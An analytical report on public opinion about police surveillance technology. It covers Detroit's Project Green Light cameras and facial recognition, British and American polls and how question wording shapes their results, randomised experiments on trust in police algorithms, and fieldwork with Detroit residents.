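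Most Detroit residents who said more police would make them feel less safe had lived in the city for at least five years, although newcomers were more likely to say so. The share was 24 percent among people who had lived there for less than five years and 8 percent among longer-term residents. For the overall figure to be 10 percent, newcomers must have been about an eighth of the population. They then account for roughly three of the ten percentage points, and longer-term residents for the other seven.

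The panel's 2022 wave included direct questions about the cameras. Lu, Moy and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit*, analysed 1,908 of the 2,339 completed questionnaires, excluding people who had not given their age, race, gender or income, and a few non-binary respondents. Of those included, 91 percent were familiar with Project Green Light and 82 percent had noticed the lights in their neighbourhood. But five years after the city bought facial recognition software, only 64 percent knew that the police used it.

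Respondents rated their comfort with facial recognition in police investigations at an average of 2.50 on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 4 (very comfortable), exactly the midpoint. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.05, close to the figure of about 1.12 that would result if equal numbers had picked each of the four answers. The average therefore reflects a city divided between comfortable and uncomfortable people more than a city of people with mild views.

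Respondents viewed the cameras more favourably. They said whether more Green Light cameras in their neighbourhood would make them feel less safe (1), make no difference (2) or make them feel safer (3). Black respondents averaged 2.56 and everyone else 2.44, a statistically significant gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers would normally call small. Because there were only three possible answers, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate the share who gave each one. For Black respondents, the share who said "safer" minus the share who said "less safe" is 0.56. The standard deviation is 0.55, so the two shares add up to 0.55² + 0.56², or about 0.62.

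| More Green Light cameras nearby would make me feel | Black respondents | Other respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer | about 59% | about 50% |
| No different | about 38% | about 43% |
| Less safe | about 3% | about 6% |

These percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know. Very few people in either group felt threatened by the cameras, far fewer than had felt threatened by the idea of more officers a year earlier. The comparison is loose because the 2021 figures are weighted and Lu and colleagues' percentages are unweighted, but it is consistent with residents worrying more about being stopped than about being filmed.

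On facial recognition, Black respondents averaged 2.49 and others 2.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The small gap is a little surprising, because all three people in the city known to have been wrongly arrested after face searches are Black. The comparison group may explain this, since people who choose to live in a majority-Black city may think about policing differently from white Americans elsewhere.

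Age mattered more than race, at least among Black women, the only group Lu and colleagues break down by age. Women of 60 and over were the most reassured by the cameras, averaging 2.67 against 2.47 for women under 40. But women under 40 were the most comfortable with facial recognition, averaging 2.73 against about 2.45 for the two older groups. Support for the camera programme therefore does not carry over to the face searches. In summarising their results, Lu and colleagues describe the older women as more comfortable with facial recognition, but their table and statistical test both show the opposite, so the table is the better source to cite on this point.

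The sample was also 71.5 percent women, in a city that is about 57 percent women. This probably distorts the averages very little. Black women averaged only 0.08 higher than Black men on the neighbourhood cameras, so correcting the imbalance would lower the overall score by about 0.01. The response rate is a bigger worry, because 9.3 percent of newly invited households took part, and people who distrust institutions may be the least likely to answer a university's letter.

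Lu and colleagues warn against reading the results as approval of surveillance, because the residents they got to know during fieldwork often saw the cameras as better than nothing. The survey questions support this caution, since they covered comfort and feelings of safety but not whether the police should be running the cameras.

The panel's most recent figures on trust concern the city government, which sponsors the cameras, not the police. In the Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 22 Toplines* (2025), 51 percent of 2,158 residents trusted the local government "some" or "a lot" to do the right thing, compared with 16 percent for the federal government. The result was mixed on a question close to what Tom Tyler meant by procedural justice: 41 percent agreed that people like them had a say in changes affecting their neighbourhood, and 28 percent disagreed.

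Most residents felt somewhat safe (58 percent) or very safe (27 percent) walking in their neighbourhood, and 12 percent did not feel safe. City officials celebrated falls in homicides, shootings and carjackings throughout 2025, but 59 percent of residents saw no change in their neighbourhood's safety over the six months before the survey. Sixteen percent thought it had become safer, and 15 percent thought it had become less safe. Seventy percent of residents said they had heard gunshots.

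### British polls and the wording of the question

British pollsters have asked about police facial recognition unusually often, because the government plans to expand it. Between a third and nine-tenths of people seem to approve, depending on the question.

The most recent results come from London. Public First polled Londoners in June 2026 for The Police Foundation, a policing think tank, which published the results in *Polling Headlines* (2026). MOPAC, the mayor's policing office, runs a continuous survey, and its *Public Voice Performance Overview* covers the year to June 2026. Two other surveys cover England and Wales. Ipsos polled 970 adults with the *Daily Mail* in February 2026 and published the results in *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray surveyed 1,001 people in January and described the survey on the University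 of Reading's research blog.

Two larger surveys are slightly older. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports answers from 3,920 people in January 2025. As the ministry responsible for policing, the Home Office is a sponsor here, and it consulted police leaders on the questionnaire. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, produced *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) with the Alan Turing Institute. The survey covers 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024.

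| Survey | Question | In favour | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Police Foundation, June 2026, London | Police use of AI "generally" | 33% | 40% |
| MOPAC, year to June 2026, London | Live facial recognition to identify violent criminals | 77% | Not given |
| Ipsos, February 2026 | 40 new vans to identify wanted criminals | 64% | 17% |
| University of Reading, January 2026 | Comfortable with searches for people on watchlists | Almost 80% | Not given |
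| University of Reading, January 2026 | Trust the police to use it responsibly | About 55% | Not given |
| Home Office, January 2025 | Facial recognition in policing | 64% | 11% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2024 | Is it beneficial? Are you concerned? | 91% see a benefit | 39% are concerned |

The Police Foundation's respondents opposed police AI in general, but almost every specific use had the support of at least 60 percent of them. The think tank attributes this to people worrying about AI in the abstract and relaxing when they hear a practical example. That may be right, but a description of a use usually includes its benefit. When asked whether the police should use AI more "if it helps them process information more quickly", 64 percent said yes, but the question gave people no way to say they doubted that it would help.

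Ipsos handled this better because it let people answer that facial recognition won't reduce crime, which 17 percent did. Another 53 percent accepted a loss of privacy in public if it helps the police catch more criminals, and 24 percent preferred to protect ordinary citizens' privacy.

Even in the Police Foundation's poll, predicting which individuals will offend did not have majority support. People aged 18 to 24 were narrowly against it, by 38 percent to 35. The other two uses without a majority were supporting judges' decisions and replacing staff. Londoners seem less willing to support software that would judge people or replace them, and 56 percent wanted the police to use AI only to assist officers, with humans making the important decisions.

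The answer options can affect a survey's results as much as the question. The Home Office reports that 97 percent of people find retrospective facial recognition acceptable, a total that combines 36 percent who said it was always acceptable, 45 percent who said usually and 16 percent who said sometimes. Many opponents of the current rules could also answer "sometimes". The same method gives 88 percent for live recognition of suspects, but only 24 percent said always and 35 percent said usually.

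People agree with many statements that they wouldn't pick out for themselves, and this affects survey answers about safety too. When Ipsos asked how people would feel about a van on their local high street, 54 percent said safer. When the Home Office asked people to tick the benefits they agreed with on a list, only 23 percent ticked feeling personally safer. Similarly, 20 percent ticked bias on the Home Office's list of concerns, while the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that 49 percent believed the technology might work less well for some groups.

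Large samples don't remove these problems. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people across the UK, found 61.3 percent in favour of police using AI, nearly twice the Police Foundation's figure for Londoners a year later. Opinion probably didn't change that much in a year. The two surveys sampled different people (CENTRIC's included 14- to 18-year-olds), and earlier questions in a survey can also affect how people answer a general one.

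The views of whoever commissions a survey seem to affect the results less than the wording does. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation that wants tighter control of the technology, was a partner in King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of over 2,000 adults in June 2025. POST, Parliament's research office, describes the survey's results as similar to the Home Office's 64 percent for and 11 percent against. The survey also found that many people did not realise how little regulation there was. Liberty calls the public "divided" and stresses that more than four in ten want the police to wait until there are laws to regulate the technology. POST's and Liberty's accounts may both be fair, because someone can support facial recognition and want a law first.

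Interests show more clearly in how people present a poll. Face Int, which sells what it calls privacy-first face verification, commissioned a poll from Opinium. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported that 70 percent of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, 72 percent wanted the public to have a say in how it is used, and two-thirds worried about wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch told Jaffer that most people see the technology as "Orwellian mass surveillance", which is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent who supported some use. McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother'*, led with Opinium's national figure on fear of error. SecurityBrief UK, apparently writing about the same polling, gave the best description of the three when it told its readers in the security industry that the public mood was "more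 conditional than outright supportive or hostile".

### Falling trust in London

The Metropolitan Police's 2025 press release advertised 85 percent support for live facial recognition and 74 percent trust in the force. MOPAC later found that support for using it to identify violent criminals had fallen seven points over the year to 77 percent, and trust had fallen four points to 70 percent. MOPAC thinks a BBC documentary in October 2025 may have damaged trust.

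Support may have fallen because trust fell, or because people felt safer and saw less need for the cameras. The share of Londoners who worried about crime also fell by four points over the same year. The headline figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

According to Newswav's *Facial recognition cameras heading to London's West End*, Mark Rowley, the force's commissioner, nevertheless said that "around 80% of Londoners support its use" and that this backing "reflects a simple truth: it works". His figure is roughly right, but it refers to using the technology to find violent criminals. His inference is wrong, because public support is not evidence that the technology works. In *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026), Big Brother Watch took the falling support as a reason to halt the technology, although at least three-quarters of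 Londoners still backed using it to find violent criminals.

Ritchie and Gray found a similar pattern nationally. Between 2020 and 2026, the share of people comfortable with watchlist searches stayed at almost 80 percent, while the share who trusted the police to use the technology responsibly fell from 63 to about 55 percent. The earlier survey covered the whole UK and the later one only England and Wales. Each included over 1,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point fall. At least a fifth of the public must now be comfortable with the searches without trusting the police to carry them out responsibly, and a poll that asks only about the technology would not identify this group.

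### Who approves

Support for facial recognition varies more with trust in the police than with any other characteristic for which the Home Office gives figures. It was 81 percent among people who trusted the police completely, 72 percent among those who trusted them somewhat, 46 percent among those who did not trust them very much, and 30 percent among those who did not trust them at all. Even in the last group, only 39 percent were opposed, and nearly a third took neither side. The Home Office warns that such differences don't establish causes. A person's politics, age or experience of crime could affect both their trust in the police and their support for facial recognition.

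Older people are more favourable in nearly every British survey. In the Police Foundation's poll, 43 percent of Londoners over 65 supported police AI in general. Among those aged 18 to 24, 27 percent supported it and 52 percent opposed it. Familiarity with technology evidently doesn't make people want the police to use it. Young people are more likely to have dealt with the police as suspects, which might explain some of the gap.

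The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 39 percent of the public were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57 percent of Black people and 52 percent of Asian people. Two-thirds of Black respondents worried about false accusations, against 54 percent of the public. To get enough respondents for this comparison, the researchers considered nine survey companies and invited all 353 Black people on the chosen company's panel, of whom 198 replied. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference from the general public is solid, though the exact percentage is uncertain. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that the institute's 2019 survey of 4,109 people included 236 from all minority ethnic groups combined.

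Combining those groups can hide differences between them. In 2022–23, MOPAC found that 80 percent of Londoners supported using live recognition to identify serious criminals. Support was seven points higher than the overall figure among Asian Londoners, five points lower among Black Londoners and eight points lower among people of mixed ethnicity. A single "ethnic minority" figure would have been close to the average and would have made it look as if race made no difference.

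In November 2021 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults. Its report, *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* (2022), found that 46 percent thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad and 27 percent were unsure. Fifty-seven percent expected crime to stay about the same, but about three-quarters expected the technology to help with solving crimes, and about as many with finding missing people, so a good many supporters may have wanted it for those purposes.

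Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* found that 40 percent of Black Americans called it a good idea and 30 percent a bad one. These figures differ modestly from those for the public as a whole. The gap was far wider on whether the police would "definitely" watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more than others, which 48 percent of Black adults and 18 percent of white adults expected. Black adults were also less likely to think that safeguards, such as letting people without criminal records opt out of the databases, would make the technology more acceptable, perhaps because people who expect the police to misuse a system don't trust them to apply the rules to themselves.

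Pew Research Center asked a broader question in 2025, and 61 percent of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in identifying suspects. "At least a small role" is easy to agree with, as is the Home Office's "sometimes".

Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel made the best-known international comparison, a 2019 online survey in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Chinese respondents may really have liked it more, but they also had less chance to hear public criticism and perhaps more reason to be careful about criticising it themselves.

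### What a majority can license

Politicians use these surveys as evidence of consent. In the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the minister was "encouraged by the findings" and read them as support for police use with the necessary safeguards. The survey broadly justifies that reading, since a split of 64 percent to 11 makes it hard to argue that the public wants a ban.

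It is weaker support for any particular system, because few people know how the systems work. Only a quarter of the Home Office's respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, and 11 percent had never heard of it. Before asking about retrospective searches, the researchers described a case in which the police have a suspect's picture and the software finds a possible match, but they didn't mention false matches. In December 2025, eleven months after people had answered, the government published the test showing that the software for these searches could produce far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. It is not known how many of the 97 percent would have answered differently if they had known this.

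Better information might not reduce support overall. Pew found that people who had heard a lot about police facial recognition were more likely to call it a bad idea, but people who already disliked it may have read more about it. Someone who learned about London's recent false alert rates could reasonably become more supportive of it.

The surveys also rarely offer an alternative. Suppose that 60 of 100 residents most want better street lighting but would take cameras over nothing, 20 most want cameras, and 20 want no cameras. Then 80 would say yes if asked whether they would like cameras, but 60 would choose lighting if asked how to spend the money. Detroit's panel has asked only the first kind of question about Green Light. There are signs that the second kind would produce different results, since 65 percent of residents in 2025 thought it very important to have community-led programmes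 to reduce violence in addition to services like policing.

A majority can also approve of a measure that will mostly affect other people. In the Home Office survey, 79 percent thought live recognition was always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, but only 36 percent thought so for low-crime areas, and 37 percent accepted it on residential streets. Most people in England and Wales do not live in high-crime areas, so many of those who approved were judging its use in places where they don't live. They may be right that the cameras do most good there, but residents of those areas have a stronger claim to be asked, and the headline results do not give their answers separately.

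Small groups barely affect a national average, even when they are unanimous. Black people make up about 4 percent of the population of England and Wales. If all of them opposed facial recognition and 64 percent of everyone else supported it, national support would still be 61 percent. In Detroit's 2025 survey, 3 percent of residents said the police had used excessive force against them in their own neighbourhood in the previous six months. These residents know more than most about what can happen in an encounter with police, but their views on police cameras could hardly change the city's average.

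Black men are the most exposed to face searches in Detroit, as BridgeDetroit's count of searches from 2021 showed. In the 2022 survey, Black men were slightly less comfortable with facial recognition than Black women (2.43 against 2.51), though the difference could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues broke down the results by age only for women, so there is no published figure for young Black men.

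## Experiments: what changes people's judgement

Londoners supported live facial recognition to identify violent criminals far more than they supported police AI in general. The wording of the questions probably explains most of that difference, but the results came from separate polls, which reached different people in different ways. Asking the same people both questions wouldn't settle how much the wording mattered, because their first answer can influence their second.

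Random assignment avoids this problem. A computer randomly picks which version of a question each person sees, so people who distrust the police, or who have had a car stolen, end up in every group in roughly equal numbers. If large groups give clearly different answers, the version they saw almost certainly caused the difference.

### Missing children and crime suspects in Detroit

University of Michigan researchers included an experiment of this kind in their survey of Detroit residents between August and October 2025. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 22 Questionnaire* (2025) first defined AI for all respondents as technology "designed to think and act like people". It then asked each person about one of five possible uses of AI by the city government, chosen at random. Two of the five involved facial recognition on video footage, one "to identify leads and solve crimes"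 and the other "to recognize and locate missing children".

| Use of AI | Support | Oppose | Agree it could harm some residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding missing children | 57% | 15% | 41% |
| Finding crime suspects | 38% | 39% | 55% |
| Monitoring neighbourhood upkeep | 38% | 32% | 40% |
| Helping residents find city services | 34% | 27% | 40% |
| Managing water and wastewater | 30% | 37% | 40% |

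Support was 38 percent among the 429 people who read about suspects and 57 percent among the 431 who read about children, a gap of 19 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is

√(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 429 + 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 431) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

This formula assumes a simple random sample, but the researchers weighted the answers to match the city's population, which adds uncertainty. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study gives a margin of error of 2.96 points for the whole survey, about 1.4 times the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. Multiplying the standard error by 1.4 gives about 4.7 points, so the true gap is probably between 10 and 28 points. The 14-point gap in expected harm is also too large to attribute to chance.

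Ha, Fan and Ostfeld (2026), in *Detroiters' Cautious and Conditional Support for Artificial Intelligence in Local Government*, conclude that residents "distinguish sharply" between protective uses and punitive ones. The difference between searches for missing children and searches for suspects supports this conclusion, but the other three uses fit it less well. Residents were as willing to let AI look for suspects as to let it look for cracked pavements. Opposition to using AI to detect leaks in the water system was only two points lower than opposition to using it to find suspects. If a dislike of surveillance and punishment explained the results, leak detection should have been much more popular. Searches for missing children had unusually high support, while searches for suspects stood out mainly for the harm residents expected from them.

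Many people seem to support using AI to find suspects even though it could hurt some residents. While 38 percent supported it, only 14 percent disagreed that it could cause such harm, so most supporters did not deny the risk.

The experiment shows that the description changed people's answers, but the two descriptions differ in the purpose of the search, the person sought and the consequences of a mistake. Police are looking for someone who needs help in one and someone who may go to prison in the other. An officer who mistakes another child for the missing one can apologise and leave, whereas Detroit's police wrongly jailed Robert Williams for 30 hours. Any of these differences may have affected residents' answers. The researchers could separate them by adding a group that reads about a search for a missing adult or a witness.

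Wording that every group read cannot explain the gap between groups, but it may have raised or lowered all the answers. The definition of AI, for example, might have made people warier. The researchers also called finding suspects a "potential use", although Detroit's police had been running face searches for years. The 38 percent is therefore less reliable than the 19-point gap.

Stating a purpose had a similar effect in an earlier study by Seng and colleagues, summarised in *Face Recognition* (Negri, Hupont and Gomez, 2024). Seng and colleagues showed 314 people short descriptions of 35 uses of facial recognition, two of which concerned crowds at public events. People were more comfortable when the description gave "public safety and law enforcement" as the purpose than when it gave none. Law enforcement worried people in Detroit but reassured them in this study because here they were comparing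 it with no stated purpose.

Police can use the same cameras and software to look for children and suspects. A sponsor who talks mainly about children may therefore win approval from people who would object to searches for suspects.

### Does trust come first?

In *Live Facial Recognition* (2020), Ben Bradford, Julia Yesberg, Jonathan Jackson and Paul Dawson found that people who trusted the police and saw them as legitimate were more likely to support police use of live facial recognition. Few people know how the software works, so they may judge it by what they think of the officers using it. The Home Office survey later found the same pattern.

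This is a correlation, so it can't show whether trust or support came first. Trust may lead people to support the technology, but people who like the cameras may also think better of the police for using them. A bad experience of being stopped as a teenager could lower both trust and support, and researchers can adjust for experiences like that only if they have measured them.

Some evidence suggests that the technology can affect trust. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, cites a 2019 experiment by Merola and colleagues in which mentioning number-plate readers lowered the trust expressed by people who already trusted the police a lot.

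Recent British surveys provide little evidence against Bradford and colleagues. The University of Reading found that trust in the police to use facial recognition responsibly had fallen by eight points since 2020, while comfort with watchlist searches had stayed almost the same. But even if trust does drive support, a fall of that size would probably reduce support only slightly. In the Home Office's figures, support was 26 points lower among people who did not trust the police very much than among those who trusted them somewhat. If 8 percent of the public moved from the second group to the first and took on its opinions, overall support would fall by only about two points (8 percent of 26), which a survey of 1,000 people could easily miss.

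Researchers can randomly give people a reason to trust a particular decision, though not a lifetime of good or bad experiences with the police. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Artificial fairness?* with 642 UK residents from a paid online panel. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2020 paper.

Each participant read a short story about a police decision. The researchers varied three things at random, which made eight versions:

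- In one scene a sergeant decided whether to stop and search some men who looked suspicious. In the other an inspector decided whether to send extra officers to a crime hotspot, leaving fewer elsewhere.
- The officer relied either on personal knowledge and experience or on an algorithm.
- The decision either worked or failed. A successful search turned up items that someone could use to commit a crime, and successful patrols cut crime by 16 percent.

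Among people who read about an algorithm, those who read about a success were more supportive of police algorithms in general, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the officer had decided without an algorithm, the outcome made no difference to this support. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Hobson and colleagues also found that success increased trust in the decision, that people who trusted the decision were more supportive of algorithms, and that trust and perceived fairness accounted for the whole link between success and support.

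This supports the 2020 explanation better than a survey could, but part of it is still a correlation, because the researchers randomised the outcome and not people's trust. Someone who likes technology may both trust an algorithm's decision and want the police to use more algorithms, without the first opinion causing the second.

### Officers, algorithms and agencies

Hobson and colleagues also tested whether people trust an algorithm less than an officer. On average they did, but only because trust was far lower in the hotspot story when the inspector used an algorithm. In the stop-and-search story, using an algorithm made almost no difference to trust.

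The researchers suggest that British people know about bias in stop and search, and so may be more open to a machine's advice there. They also suggest that a decision about a whole neighbourhood may seem more serious. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the algorithm did worst in the story that most resembles place-based prediction.

The paper's results show no overall difference in how fair people thought the algorithm and the officer were. People thought the algorithm slightly fairer in the stop-and-search story and less fair in the hotspot story. According to the paper's summary, however, people see an algorithm's decision as less fair.

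Whether a search found something mattered more to people's judgements than the choice between officer and algorithm. People saw identical searches as fairer and less biased when they found something, even though the officer could not have known the outcome when deciding. Tom Tyler treated the fairness of a process as separate from its result, but here the result changed people's view of the process. This suggests that good crime figures could make a programme seem fairer without any change in how officers treat people.

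Schiff and colleagues looked at the agency instead of the software. Between November 2021 and January 2022 they surveyed 4,198 Americans, weighting the answers to represent likely voters. Each person read that either the local sheriff or the FBI was considering an AI tool, which would either predict where crime was likely or review cases for officer misconduct. Half the descriptions added that the agency lacked the money and expertise to use the tool fully.

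People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. The table compares this difference with the effects in the British experiment, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The two studies measured different kinds of trust, so only the rough sizes of the effects are comparable.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on trust, in standard deviations |
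| --- | --- |
| Officer's judgement instead of an algorithm, stop and search (Hobson and colleagues) | 0.03 |
| Officer's judgement instead of an algorithm, hotspot patrols (Hobson and colleagues) | 0.77 |
| Success instead of failure (Hobson and colleagues) | 0.57 |
| Local sheriff instead of the FBI (Schiff and colleagues) | 0.24 |

The sheriff's advantage almost disappeared when people said whether they supported the plan, at 0.06 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Average support was slightly below the midpoint of the scale for both agencies. People were somewhat more willing to pay taxes or share personal data for the sheriff's tool. If trust in an agency strongly drives support for its technology, a clear rise in trust should have brought a larger rise in support.

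Schiff and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for officials who are closer to home, but their breakdown by party makes politics a more convincing explanation than local loyalty.

 

Republicans trusted the sheriff about 0.6 points more than the FBI, while strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so a city police chief, such as Detroit's, might not have the same advantage.

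Democrats also felt about 16 points cooler towards the police on a 100-point scale, yet strong Democrats supported predictive policing more than strong Republicans did (2.99 against 2.70 out of five). Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may like AI more in general, or may prefer an algorithm's bias to an officer's. Either explanation would mean that support for predictive policing depends on more than people's opinions of the police.

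### Telling people about errors, risks and safeguards

The Ford School of Public Policy's *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026) reports that Mara Ostfeld, one of the Detroit researchers, advised the city to win residents' trust before it expands its use of AI, by telling them what the systems are for and how it will protect their information. The advice is sensible, but the Detroit experiment didn't test it, because no group received an explanation of the safeguards.

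In an American poll reported by Security Magazine, support for using facial recognition to find suspects rose with the accuracy stated in the question. But a phrase such as "right 80 percent of the time" can mean several things, as the two rival error rates for London's early trials showed. People told one of those rates might answer very differently from people told the other, and an experiment could easily test this.

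Everyone in the experiment by Schiff and colleagues read that AI systems "may be prone to errors" and may violate privacy without reducing crime. This warning made the descriptions more balanced, but because everyone read it, the experiment could not test whether it affected people's views. The researchers did vary whether the agency admitted that it lacked money and expertise, and the admission had no measurable effect on trust or support. People may not have seen why expertise matters, or they may have given the agency credit for being honest.

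Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found stronger reactions in Britain. They gave participants descriptions of either people or AI handling tax, welfare benefits or bail risk assessments. Bail risk assessment resembles person-based prediction. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply in all three areas when the descriptions stressed that officials could not understand the system's decisions, that the government could not easily stop relying on it, or that citizens could not challenge it.

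Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early benefits hide problems that later damage trust. Detroit's history somewhat resembles this, since the city promoted quick police responses years before most residents heard about the face searches. But people had good reason to trust a system less when nobody could challenge it, because such a system is worse than one with an appeal process. The result therefore does not show that being honest about a well-designed system would damage trust. To test that, researchers would need to tell another group that citizens can understand and challenge the decisions.

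Explaining an individual prediction may have less effect than people hope. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience to choose places to patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read some investigation notes, picked a hotspot, saw an AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. They were randomly shown either no explanation of the AI's choice or one in text, pictures or both.

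The explanations had no measurable effect on trust among the 180 participants, although people found the pictures useful. The retired officers reported more trust when they saw text and pictures together, but the 12 officers were split into four groups, so that result is based on about three people. Explanations did not help the officers or the 180 participants recognise when the AI was wrong. Twelve of the 180 said they followed the AI when its explanation was hard to understand. This is worrying for any safeguard that relies on a human check.

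The task may explain part of this failure. The researchers had decided in advance which answers were correct, and the AI was right in only four rounds. A clear account of its reasoning might not have revealed its mistakes. The participants were also playing police officers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an explanation would reassure someone living in a hotspot.

Surveys often include safeguards in a question without testing whether they change people's answers. A majority in the CENTRIC survey supported police AI provided it came with strong accountability, oversight and legal protections, according to Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*. A police force can learn from this what people say they want, but not how many would change their minds if they got it. Detroit would be a good place to find out, because researchers could describe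 the 2019 rules on face searches to one random group of residents and the stricter 2024 rules to another.

### Race, police contact and real consequences

The experiments provide little evidence on whether Black people react differently to these descriptions. Schiff and colleagues found that Black Americans were less supportive of predictive policing, relative to software for detecting police misconduct, than other Americans were. This is weak evidence, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and was one of four outcomes tested. The other three, trust, willingness to pay taxes and willingness to share data, showed no significant difference.

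The British experiment had only 29 Black participants across eight versions of the story, an average of fewer than four per version. Two-thirds of the participants were women and more than half were under 35. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair, but it doesn't make an online panel representative of the country. An older or less white group might have reacted differently.

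Detroit's panel is better in this respect because the researchers recruited people from randomly drawn addresses. Ha and colleagues did not publish results by race, but Black residents make up 74 percent of the weighted sample. If the purpose had made no difference to them, the gap among everyone else would have to be about 73 points to produce the overall gap of 19. That is very implausible, so Black Detroiters almost certainly responded to the purpose too.

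The effect of police contact is harder to establish. In the same survey, 21 percent of residents, or about 90 in each of the five groups, reported contact with the police in their neighbourhood in the previous six months. Because these numbers are small, the gap between children and suspects would have to differ by more than about 20 points between these residents and everyone else for researchers to be confident that the difference was real. Only about 13 people in each group had experienced excessive force, which is far too few for this comparison.

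All these experiments used imagined situations, and the participants had nothing at stake. Hobson and colleagues paid people 88 pence for about nine minutes of reading and answering questions. These participants did not live in the hotspot or risk a search by the sergeant in the story. Agreeing to higher taxes for a sheriff's software is also easier than paying them. Someone whom officers have stopped twice on the way home remembers how they spoke, whether they explained themselves and what the neighbours saw, and may give those memories much more weight than any description of the software.

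## Fieldwork and history: why residents judge as they do

Researchers have twice talked at length with people who live or work near Detroit's cameras. Lu and colleagues worked with 22 Eastside residents from autumn 2021, alongside the 2022 survey in which Detroiters viewed the cameras more favourably than face searches. Treffers interviewed 20 people by phone or video between December 2021 and March 2023. Ten ran Project Green Light sites, and the other ten came from block clubs, neighbourhood associations and community development corporations, which are non-profits that build homes and try to revive shopping streets.

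Small groups like these are better for finding residents' reasons than for measuring how common those reasons are. If Lu and colleagues had drawn their 22 residents at random and half had praised the cameras, the true share in the city could have been from about 30 to 70 percent. But they would have had about a 90 percent chance of meeting at least one person with a view that a tenth of residents hold (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.90).

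Neither sample was random, so some views may be missing. All 22 residents in the Eastside sample were Black, 19 were women, their average age was 61, and four-fifths had household incomes below $30,000. Thirteen of Treffers's 20 interviewees were white, although about four in five people in the city are Black. He recruited by email, which missed many petrol stations and liquor shops, and only two of his ten Green Light sites were commercial establishments. He suggests that white people may also have been more comfortable talking about police surveillance.

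### "Better than nothing"

Lu and colleagues held focus groups, interviews and educational workshops with two local organisations, one of which supports people in public housing. They sum up the residents' attitude to the cameras as "better than nothing" and divide it into three compromises.

The first is that cameras may record a crime even if they don't prevent it. These residents had reason to think about crime. One man had nearly been robbed at a cash machine near his home, and had lived through break-ins and gunfire into his house. Another resident said that if someone pulls a gun, "that camera's not going to save you", though it might help to catch the person later. A woman in her early fifties hoped there would at least be footage if something happened to her. Their view is close to what the outcome studies found, and they apparently doubted the city's publicity about deterrence.

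The second compromise is that the software is biased but may improve. The women knew about the wrongful arrests, and one pointed out that a system would struggle with people who change their hair every week. A resident in her late sixties put the accuracy of facial recognition below 70 percent and said she would trust it only if a person also looked at the picture. Several people did look at the picture in Porcha Woodruff's case, and she was still wrongly arrested. But the resident compared the software to mobile phones and expected the problems to be gone by the time her grandson was 20.

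In the third, residents accept that the cameras are expensive because the city is at last doing something for their neighbourhood. The evidence for this is thinner. Residents told Lu and colleagues that "the city has forgotten us" and that whole blocks looked like a war zone. One doubted that cameras bring safety but said, "I'd rather have them than not have them". A block club president also wanted the city's attention, in the form of a dog park, a basketball court and a community garden. None of the residents quoted on this point mentions the cameras' cost or credits the city for them, so that part seems to be the researchers' interpretation.

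Lu and colleagues disclose that the first author has taken part in local organising against surveillance and policing, and that they wrote the paper partly to help such campaigns. The first author also did most of the fieldwork and the first round of analysis, which colleagues then reviewed and community partners checked. This is no reason to doubt the quotations, but it may have affected how the researchers interpreted them. For example, they write that the hope for better software reflects a need for accountability and should not be taken as enthusiasm for improved surveillance. But the woman who compared the software to phones seems to have meant only that technology gets better.

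They mainly argue that favourable survey answers do not amount to public support. They worry about this because, in their account, politicians used Black Americans' positive survey answers about policing to build support for the 1994 federal crime bill and ignored the reasons behind those answers. The fieldwork does show that people who answer favourably can still have considerable doubts.

But a resident who would rather have cameras than go without them still has a real preference. She would presumably think herself worse off if the city switched the cameras off and put nothing in their place. An official can fairly cite her as wanting to keep the cameras, but not as endorsing the police budget.

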